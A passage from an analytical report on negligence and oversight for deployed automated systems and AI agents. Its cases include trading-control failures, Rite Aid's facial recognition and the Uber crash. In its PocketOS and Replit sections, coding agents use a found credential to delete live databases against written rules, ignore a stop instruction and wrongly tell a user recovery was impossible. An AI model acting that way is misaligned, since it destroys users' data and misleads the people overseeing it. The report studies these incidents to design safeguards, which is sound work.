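Most missed installations would do little harm. If one in 500 led to a loss of $460 million, the check would reduce the yearly chance of disaster by 0.36 ÷ 500, or about 1 in 1,400, and Knight should have paid for it. If only one in 5,000 did, the reduction would be about 1 in 14,000, and the check would be too expensive unless it also prevented enough smaller losses. Both rates might have seemed plausible beforehand, but they lead to opposite answers under the Hand formula.

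Earlier incidents are better evidence than guesses. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system, but the SEC found that it did not broadly consider whether it could prevent erroneous orders from other systems or causes. A precaution that costs $100,000 a year pays for itself if it prevents one loss of that size every 75 years.

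A court can also consider the precautions the firm already took in other parts of its business. Other groups at Knight kept written procedures for installing code, and some strategies in one trading group shut down automatically when they reached a loss limit. Nobody needed hindsight to think of these precautions, and they were evidently practicable.

The case for a firm-wide limit depends less on hindsight than the case for a second check. Justifying the check requires estimating the chance that a missed server will contain defective code that an order then activates, while justifying the limit requires estimating only the chance that the router will trade too much for any reason. That chance is larger and easier to foresee. The market access rule also already required such a limit, so the SEC did not have to show that Knight would have found it worthwhile.

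### Merrill Lynch's ineffective limits

According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill Lynch set some of its automatic limits "so high that it rendered them ineffective", and it disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. For one stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, the limit was 5 million shares per order, or roughly three months' normal trading.

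*Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a post on the legal blog SEC Actions, describes an order from April 2013 to sell 381,020 shares in Qualys, a software company. Merrill Lynch sent the order using the wrong algorithm, and the share price fell by more than 99 per cent in under two seconds. Most orders from that part of the business had limits of between 5 million and 25 million shares, so this order was far too small to trigger one.

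Merrill Lynch regularly reviewed its controls and concluded that they were working as expected, but it did not consider whether the limits made sense. After the SEC began investigating, the firm reduced some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. It later paid a $12.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

The hindsight objection is weak here because Merrill Lynch could look up how many shares were normally traded in a day, and each disruption gave it another reason to reconsider its limits. A deployer can check whether its own limits would have stopped past mistakes and near misses.

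### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

Several layers of limits at Citigroup's London trading business blocked most of a huge mistaken order but still let $1.4 billion of sales through. Two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, published their findings in May 2024.

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their dollar value. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

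The trader looked at a field that normally showed the basket's value. A price feed had failed, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected number. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling.

Some of these warnings came from hard blocks, which the trader could not override. The rest came from soft blocks, which let an order proceed once the trader dismisses the warning. Citigroup had a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million, but without market data its warning could not show the total. The trader dismissed all the soft-block warnings at once. A final box correctly showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

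The FCA traced what happened to the orders:

| Stage | Orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks when the trader entered it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion |

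The system was selling the shares gradually. By the time the trader noticed something wrong and cancelled the basket at 9.10 a.m., it had sold $1.4 billion worth, including parts of orders it later suspended. Two teams were supposed to be monitoring trades, but neither had alerted the trader. Citigroup lost $48 million, and one European share index briefly fell by more than 4 per cent.

The FCA concluded that a hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped every order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, so it is difficult to argue that the idea was obvious only in hindsight. The London desk added the same control eleven days after the error, with a limit of $4 billion. That is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so one of the other limits would have to stop smaller mistakes.

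Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the error. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that traders in another part of the business had changed a maximum-value control 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval.

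The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.88 million, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA. The PRA considered the failings more serious because it had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls since 2018, as had the firm's own risk and compliance staff.

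The software let the trader continue when a missing price feed prevented it from calculating the basket's value. Agents could easily have the same flaw. A safer design blocks an action if it cannot complete the check, although a broken data feed could then stop legitimate work. A deployer might accept that interruption for a large payment but need a manual alternative for a hospital's prescriptions.

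### The PocketOS deletion

Evidence about agents that deleted company data is weaker than the regulators' findings, because it comes mainly from the people affected and from companies defending their products. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. Within two days, its founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, had deleted the database in nine seconds.

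Crane wrote that the agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing changes, when a login credential did not match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access token, which works like a password for software, in an unrelated file. It used the token to send one command to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the live database.

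The agent's task, its instructions and the token's original purpose come from Crane's account. Railway independently confirmed the most important parts of that account. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and that the interface had carried out the deletion immediately.

Crane emphasized that the agent had broken written safety rules. The agent later quoted one that prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" without an explicit request. Git is a program for managing versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover deleting a database, although its purpose was clear. The agent also wrote that it had guessed and had not read Railway's documentation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* warned against treating this apparent confession as real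 understanding. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but the deletion shows that the instructions did not prevent it.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and said that Railway gave no warning that it could also delete data and no way for customers to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab replied that customers could restrict a token to one project or even one environment, but acknowledged that the process did not make the right choice obvious. A token restricted to the staging environment should not have been able to delete live data. Crane still had a point, because these restrictions limited which part of an account a token could reach but did not separate managing domains from deleting storage.

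They also disagreed about the backups. Crane said Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so both disappeared together and PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, customers arrived at car rental firms that could not find their bookings. Abdelwahab said the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also kept copies elsewhere in case of a disaster. Crane confirmed on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

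Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway let customers undo a deletion for 48 hours on its website, but not through its programming interface. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the company extended the delay to the interface after the incident. Railway had received a warning eleven days before the incident, when a customer described deleting the wrong volume through the same interface in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the interface "bypasses this safeguard". No agent was reported to be involved in that mistake, which suggests that the missing delay was already dangerous for people.

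Crane blamed Cursor and Railway for the loss, but the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributed it partly to a decision to give an agent access to live systems. By Crane's account, nobody deliberately gave the agent that access, but PocketOS had left a powerful token where the agent could read it. Whatever Railway's failings, PocketOS could have run the agent on a machine with no live credentials and kept a recent backup with another company.

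### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language requests, deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent nine days building an app with the agent and had told it to stop making changes. His instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

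The number of warnings and the conversations with the agent come from Lemkin's and SaaStr's accounts. Fortune reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible". The agent told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he tried anyway and succeeded. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out that Replit's documentation had already described the restore feature.

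SaaStr admitted that it had not realized the app used one database for both development and live data. Any experiment could therefore damage real records, whatever the agent had been told. Replit responded by separating the two. According to its current documentation, *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the live database, although for most apps it can read a copy. When a user publishes an update that changes the database's structure, Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

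These two incidents show that a deployer cannot rely on written instructions alone to protect important data. Crane called such instructions "advisory, not enforcing", and Replit now withholds the permission itself. The incidents do not show how often agents ignore written instructions, because people rarely publish accounts of agents that follow them.

Crane also wanted destructive commands to require confirmation that an agent could not give itself, for example by text message. This requirement would probably have saved PocketOS's database, because nobody there wanted to delete anything. But Citigroup's trader confirmed a $196 billion order after dismissing hundreds of warnings. Confirmation is most useful when requests are rare and the message states plainly what will happen, such as "Delete the live customer database".

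### What to forbid, cap, delay or make reversible

A deployer should begin by listing everything the agent could do with the credentials and tools it can reach. This will usually include more than the agent is supposed to do. For example, PocketOS's agent had a task in the staging environment but could reach a token for the whole account.

It makes sense to forbid actions that the agent seldom needs and that could cause severe harm, such as deleting live data, changing its own permissions and reading stored passwords. The burden is small in Hand's terms, because a person can do these things when necessary. The system that holds the data or money should enforce the ban, so that the agent cannot avoid it by using another tool.

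Actions that an agent performs all day need caps instead. Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $200, processes 50 a minute, and would run for 30 minutes before anyone stopped it. The possible loss is

200 × 50 × 30 = $300,000

An additional cap of $20,000 an hour on total refunds would reduce this to $20,000, or at most $40,000 if the fault continued into a second hour. The deployer can set the cap by adding a margin to the total refunded in its busiest normal hours. If the cap is too low, it will interrupt legitimate work and staff will want to raise it. They should be able to, but only with someone else's approval and for a fixed time. Under that rule, Citigroup's pandemic setting would have expired unless somebody had renewed it.

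A delay suits actions that are rarely urgent, such as closing an account or paying a new supplier. It is useful only if somebody learns of the pending action in time to stop it. Railway emailed customers a restore link when they deleted a volume through its website. A 48-hour delay might still be too short for a small business that receives such an email at the start of a long weekend.

If an action can be reversed, the agent can work quickly and people still have time to find mistakes. Software can hide a deleted record for a period before erasing it, or keep earlier versions of a document. Backups need separate credentials as well as separate storage, since an agent that can delete the original may otherwise delete the copy. Some actions are hard to reverse. A company cannot recall a confidential email once someone has read it, so it may need to require approval before the agent sends one.

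These limits don't prevent every harm. An agent could stay within every cap and still issue hundreds of refunds to the wrong people, or refuse every customer who deserved one. A deployer still has to supervise the quality of the agent's decisions.

### Who may stop it, and how often to practise

The SEC criticized Knight for not giving its technology staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A deployer can write a shutdown rule that staff can apply without understanding the fault. For example, staff might have to stop an agent if its spending reaches twice the normal hourly rate and nobody can explain why within two minutes.

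Whoever is watching the agent should be able to stop it without a manager's permission. Restarting it can require a second person, because restarting is usually less urgent. An unnecessary stop delays some work, while Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. If people depend on the service, the deployer also needs another way to provide it, such as staff who can process urgent cases by hand.

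The stop control should not depend on the agent's cooperation. Crane described an earlier incident in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction but ran more commands. Cancelling the agent's credentials or cutting its connection is more reliable than telling it to stop. The control also has to cancel work the agent has already started elsewhere, such as scheduled payments. Knight's attempted repair is a good reason to stop a system before trying to fix it.

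Rehearsing the stop control once a year, as often as the market access rule requires a review, is a reasonable minimum. An agent that can move money or delete data probably needs a rehearsal every few months, and another whenever its model, tools or permissions change. Some rehearsals should take place at awkward times, such as when the usual staff are away. Citigroup's error happened on a public holiday, when another desk was covering for the team that usually monitored such trades.

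Each rehearsal should measure how long it takes to notice a problem and stop the agent. If the company in the refund example had assumed five minutes, it would have estimated a possible loss of $50,000. If a rehearsal then took 30 minutes, the estimate would rise to $300,000, and the company would need a lower cap or a faster way to stop the agent.

Staff should practise restoring data too. Crane and Lemkin both had to find out during an emergency what they could recover. The safest method is to restore the data to a separate copy and confirm afterwards that no live system is using that copy. Knight lost $7.5 million in 2011 after a disaster-recovery exercise because a trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday.

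## Supervising the system in use

People can supervise a working agent by approving each action before it takes effect, examining a sample afterwards, or responding to alerts about unusual cases.

### Approvals, samples and alerts

Requiring a person to approve each action in advance can prevent harm, including irreversible harm, but every action has to wait for approval. Reviewing a random sample of completed cases gives a fair estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes, including unexpected ones, though it comes too late for the customers whose cases went wrong. Alerts direct reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong, and the software can hold those cases until someone has looked at them. However, alerts catch only the problems they are designed to recognize.

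Suppose an agent decides 10,000 refund requests a day and gets 50 wrong. Suppose also that the alerts flag 100 cases a day, including 30 of the mistakes, and that reviewers notice 80 per cent of the mistakes in the cases they examine.

| Method | Cases checked | Minutes each | Hours a day | Mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every decision | 10,000 | 2 | 333 | 40 |
| Random sample of 2 per cent | 200 | 5 | 17 | About 1 |
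| Alerts | 100 | 10 | 17 | 24 |

If each reviewer can check carefully for six hours a day, reviewing every decision takes about 56 people. Ten reviewers would have only about 22 seconds per decision and would probably miss far more than 20 per cent of the mistakes.

On these figures, alerts find many more mistakes than sampling does in the same time. But 20 mistakes a day occur in cases that trigger no alert, and without a sample the company would not know about them. Sampling also helps reveal sudden changes. If a new version of the model raised the error rate to 5 per cent, a sample of 200 would contain about ten mistakes on the first day instead of one.

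Most deployers will therefore need to require approval for rare actions that could do serious damage, set alerts for suspicious cases and review a random sample of everything else. The British insurance broker Reassured now has AI audit all of its two million monthly calls, up from 12 per cent, and flag problems for people to review, according to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*. If the software flags just 1 per cent of calls, staff have 20,000 a month to review, so the broker has to consider its reviewers' time when it sets the threshold for flagging.

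### Rite Aid's facial recognition

Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. The software compared customers' faces with a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people. When it found a likely match, it usually sent the customer's picture and the watchlist picture to employees' phones with an instruction, most often to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Employees were supposed to act only if they believed the match was correct, so an employee decided whether to act on each alert.

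The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Rite Aid in December 2023. The FTC (2023) alleged that the company had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent harm to customers.

Rite Aid did not test the software's accuracy before using it, and did not ask its first supplier whether anyone else had. That supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid ran a pilot in a few stores but did not measure how many alerts were false. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed a single risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". When Rite Aid changed suppliers, it again did not ask for evidence of accuracy.

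The company also did not keep track of whether alerts were right. Its first system had no way to record this. The second did, but between December 2019 and July 2020 employees left about two thirds of alerts without a recorded outcome, although company policy required one for each. Some of the errors were obvious without any record. Over five days, a single watchlist picture produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country. Another picture, which staff had added in the Bronx, produced more than 1,000 alerts in about two months, nearly all of them around Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3 per cent of those alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match.

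Staff were supposed to get one or two hours of training, but Rite Aid rarely checked that they had. The training covered how to use the websites and apps and how to add people to the watchlist. It included little or nothing about false matches, and nothing about how to compare two faces. The alerts generally left out the software's confidence score. Rite Aid also told employees to call out the suspect's name before asking anyone to leave, but most watchlist entries had no name.

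Rite Aid employees acting on false facial recognition matches followed customers around, searched them, accused them of theft in front of family and colleagues, and ordered them out before they could buy medicine. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another store, they called the police about a Black woman after the software matched her with a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". About 80 per cent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the stores with facial recognition were in areas where another group was the largest.

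Rite Aid could have checked its alerts with little effort. The 1,000 alerts from the Bronx picture were nearly 5 per cent of all alerts in those months, so the total was probably a little over 20,000. Comparing the two pictures in each of 400 randomly chosen alerts, at five minutes per alert, would have taken about 33 hours. In Hand's terms, that is a very small burden compared with repeated false accusations.

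The check would have been worth making even with good software, because only a tiny share of customers are on a watchlist. Suppose that ten of 100,000 customers are on the list. If the software recognizes nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others, it produces 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. An employee who assumes that an alert is usually right will accuse many innocent people.

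The FTC announced a proposed settlement that would bar Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company would also have to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them. If it used another automated biometric system, it would have to tell customers when it added them to a database or took action against them, and investigate their complaints. According to the FTC's explanation for businesses, the company would also need solid proof of accuracy before deployment, continued testing and proper staff training. It would have to shut the system down if it had reason to believe that errors were contributing to a risk of harm.

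Because the case settled, no court tested the allegations. The FTC was also enforcing a ban on unfair business practices, which has its own legal test, and did not have to prove negligence towards any particular customer. Its complaint is still useful to a claimant because it lists precautions that a regulator considered reasonable for a company that had bought its software from a vendor.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

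On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and cameras:

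| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" without predicting that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.2 | The software registers that a collision is imminent and starts a one-second pause, without an alert |
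| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The pause ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

Uber's developers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed Herzberg's classification, it also discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. Uber said it had added the one-second pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, Vasquez had to recognize the danger without any warning from the software. Uber had also disabled the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car.

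Vasquez looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and did so 23 times in the last three minutes. According to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*, the NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was visually distracted by her phone, on which she was streaming a television show.

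It also criticized Uber's risk assessment, supervision of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. A few months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber, which had already settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

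Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* uses the case as an example of an operator who becomes a "liability sponge", absorbing blame for a badly designed system. Htin argues that people disengage when they have to watch a machine that seldom fails. This explains why Uber should have expected some inattention, but it does not fully excuse someone who watches a television show while responsible for a moving car. Vasquez and Uber were both at fault, and Uber could have discovered her inattention by watching a sample of its own recordings.

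Better alerts might also have saved Herzberg. The software had already reclassified her when the car was about 243 feet away, 3.9 seconds before impact. An operator who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at the rate police calculated was possible could have stopped in about 170 feet. Warning the operator whenever the software keeps reclassifying something in the road would cause more false alarms, but handling them is part of a test-car operator's job.

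Supervisors of agents may have even less time, given that PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. If an action can do serious harm before a person can react, the deployer has to require approval beforehand or block the action.

### Research on human review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot do what these policies expect, such as recognize when an algorithm is wrong. The policies can therefore make an unreliable system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors onto front-line staff. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works.

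Green opposes treating the presence of a reviewer as proof of safety. He does not argue that automated decisions are safer without people, and Robodebt caused enormous harm after officials removed compliance officers from the process. A deployer can respond to Green's concern by measuring how many errors its own reviewers catch.

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over other evidence, support much of what Green says. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82 to 45.5 per cent. Fewer errors would probably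 get through in a hospital, because a good system would be wrong much less often.

People can also trust a machine they have just seen fail. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which every participant followed a robot guide during a simulated fire, even though the robot had malfunctioned earlier. A realistic emergency leaves little time to think, so this result may apply better to someone facing an urgent alert than to an office worker checking refunds.

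Other results favour review. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who decided which calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania needed investigation. A technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. They had spoken to the callers and could see other records about the family, which gave them grounds to question the score, whereas Rite Aid's employees usually had two pictures and no training.

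In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful for judging what the agent handles badly or cannot see, such as whether a customer has a complaint that does not fit the refund form.

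Htin gives an extreme example of this problem, a medical tool that finds tumours doctors cannot see. Doctors could not verify each result by eye, so the burden of requiring them to do so, B in the Hand formula, "effectively approaches infinity". But a hospital could take other precautions, such as comparing the tool's results with later biopsies and no longer using it if too many were wrong.

### Approving an agent's actions

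Coding agents commonly ask permission before they run a command or edit a file, and users can tire of answering. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

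Perhaps users become complacent, or perhaps they learn to watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong, which may be a better use of their attention than approving every command. The figures cannot show which explanation is right, because they record how often people interrupted but not how many harmful actions they missed. The figures also come from the company that sells the agent.

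Deployers can reduce the number of permission prompts without giving up control by confining the agent to certain files and network connections. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that doing this had cut prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use. Fewer prompts leave people more time for the important ones. The Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings at once is an extreme example of what happens when there are too many.

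### Reviewing AI-written code

Most experiments on human review last a few hours, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each developer completed. The company met the target after ten months, and by then it was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

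The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, leaving about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while people continued to approve about half without a comment.

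Applying these percentages to the larger total suggests that the number of changes with a written human comment rose by about two thirds, so people did not review less overall. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, because their share rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total grew much larger.

The quality measures did not get worse. The proportion of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. The human reviewers who remained also seem to have taken AI-written code seriously. After the company set its target, AI-written changes received about 9 per cent more human comments than other comparable changes and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to completion.

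A deployer could cite this study as evidence that it can reduce human review without an immediate fall in quality. The study gives weaker support for the claim that review had been unnecessary. He and colleagues warned that counting reversals and quick fixes misses many defects, security incidents and maintenance problems, and that the company may have used AI for safer changes. The study also covered only one company, which had unusually large AI budgets, and had no comparison group in which people continued to review almost everything.

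He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may go through without human review, and monitoring which code people no longer look at. A written decision to let AI review corrections to a help page, but not changes to the payment system, would also be much easier for a deployer to defend in court than a gradual decline in review that nobody chose.

Htin suggests ways to keep reviewers alert, including making them record their own view before they see the machine's. A judge, for example, might have to write down reasons before seeing a risk score and then explain any difference. Htin also recommends practising on failures. These steps take time, so they suit a loan decision or a medical diagnosis better than thousands of small refunds. For refunds, planting known errors, as when testing the agent, takes less time.

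### What regulators ask of deployers

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires organizations that deploy "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A software agent that handles a shop's refunds would usually fall outside these rules.

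Article 26 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, override them and remain aware of automation bias, and Article 26 requires deployers to choose competent people. But neither article sets a minimum rate at which reviewers must catch errors, and awareness of a bias may not be enough to overcome it. Htin is therefore partly right that laws such as the AI Act require oversight without ensuring that people are capable of it. For some biometric identification, the Act also requires two people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, though two of Rite Aid's untrained employees might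 still have made the same mistake.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, warned in October 2026 that companies remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously (Hodge, 2026, *Companies responsible for decisions made by ‘autonomous’ AI, says ICO*). British data protection law also gives people safeguards against significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, including the right to have a person intervene. An employee who approves every recommendation in 22 seconds may not be meaningfully involved.

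The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026). A firm and its senior managers remain responsible for a system whether they built it or bought it (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". The FCA is particularly concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed. It has also said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

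The FCA has not told firms to approve every action, but a bank that only reviewed a weekly sample of its agent's actions would have trouble showing that it could control the agent's payments in real time. Firms also have to prepare for their customers' agents. Albu reports that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with one, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments it orders. A bank can train its staff to supervise its own agent, but it can't make a customer who has stopped reading approval requests on a phone start reading them again.

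## Responding when an agent causes harm

When an agent causes harm, the deployer has to stop it, preserve the logs, warn the people affected, report to the authorities, find the cause and decide whether to restart. These steps overlap. People need a warning before anyone knows the cause, and a reporting deadline can expire while engineers are still investigating.

### The first hours

An organization should stop a harmful agent before trying to repair it. Knight Capital attempted a repair first, and this spread the fault. The organization should usually cut the agent's connections and cancel its credentials but leave the machine running, because switching it off can erase evidence held in memory.

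The deployer should then copy the agent's instructions, model version and permissions, along with every command it issued and any approvals people gave. The agent must not be able to change these copies. The deployer should also suspend automatic deletion of old logs.

The deployer should first warn people who can still reduce their losses. If an agent has taken a company's passwords, the company can replace them within minutes of finding out. The warning can be incomplete as long as it separates what the deployer has confirmed from what the deployer is still checking.

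Finding the cause means explaining both what the agent did and why the controls failed. Someone who does not need the system back in service should then decide whether to restart it, because the team that runs it will be under pressure to accept the first plausible repair.

### Reporting deadlines

No single rule requires every deployer to report harm by an agent. These are the main deadlines that may apply:

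| Rule | Who must report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law | Organizations responsible for personal data, after a breach that may put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Financial firms, after a major technology incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Many larger organizations in sectors such as energy, transport and health, after a significant incident | 24 hours after becoming aware |
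| US banking regulators' notification rule | Banks, after a serious computer incident | 36 hours after determining that it has happened |
| SEC disclosure rules | Companies with publicly traded shares, after a material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after deciding that it is material |

Most of these rules deal with data, security or interrupted services. An agent that wrongly refused 500 refunds would probably trigger none of them. An agent that deleted customers' bookings might trigger one, because European and British law treats the accidental loss of personal data as a breach even if no outsider sees it.

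The time limits for reporting start at different points. Three of the rules give a company time to assess the incident first, but delaying the assessment does not extend the limit. Under European data protection guidance, an organization is aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred, and it should investigate suspicions promptly. The law also allows reports in stages, so an organization cannot put off its first report because some details are missing.

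Rules written for AI currently add little to deployers' obligations. The EU's AI Act will require deployers to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems once Article 26, which has been postponed, applies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most advanced models, who have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer whose agents broke into another company's computers might not have to report it as a loss of control.

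### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

In October 2023, Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, filed its first report on a crash to federal regulators on time, but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

On the evening of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran over her before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

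Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on the morning of 3 October. Staff tried to play a full video in several meetings, but a poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise was preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed its car for the first impact, and it gave journalists an account that left out the dragging.

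Each regulator learned the full facts differently:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, required a written report within a day and an update after ten days. Neither mentioned the dragging. NHTSA has since relaxed the first deadline to five days.
- California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole video on 3 October.
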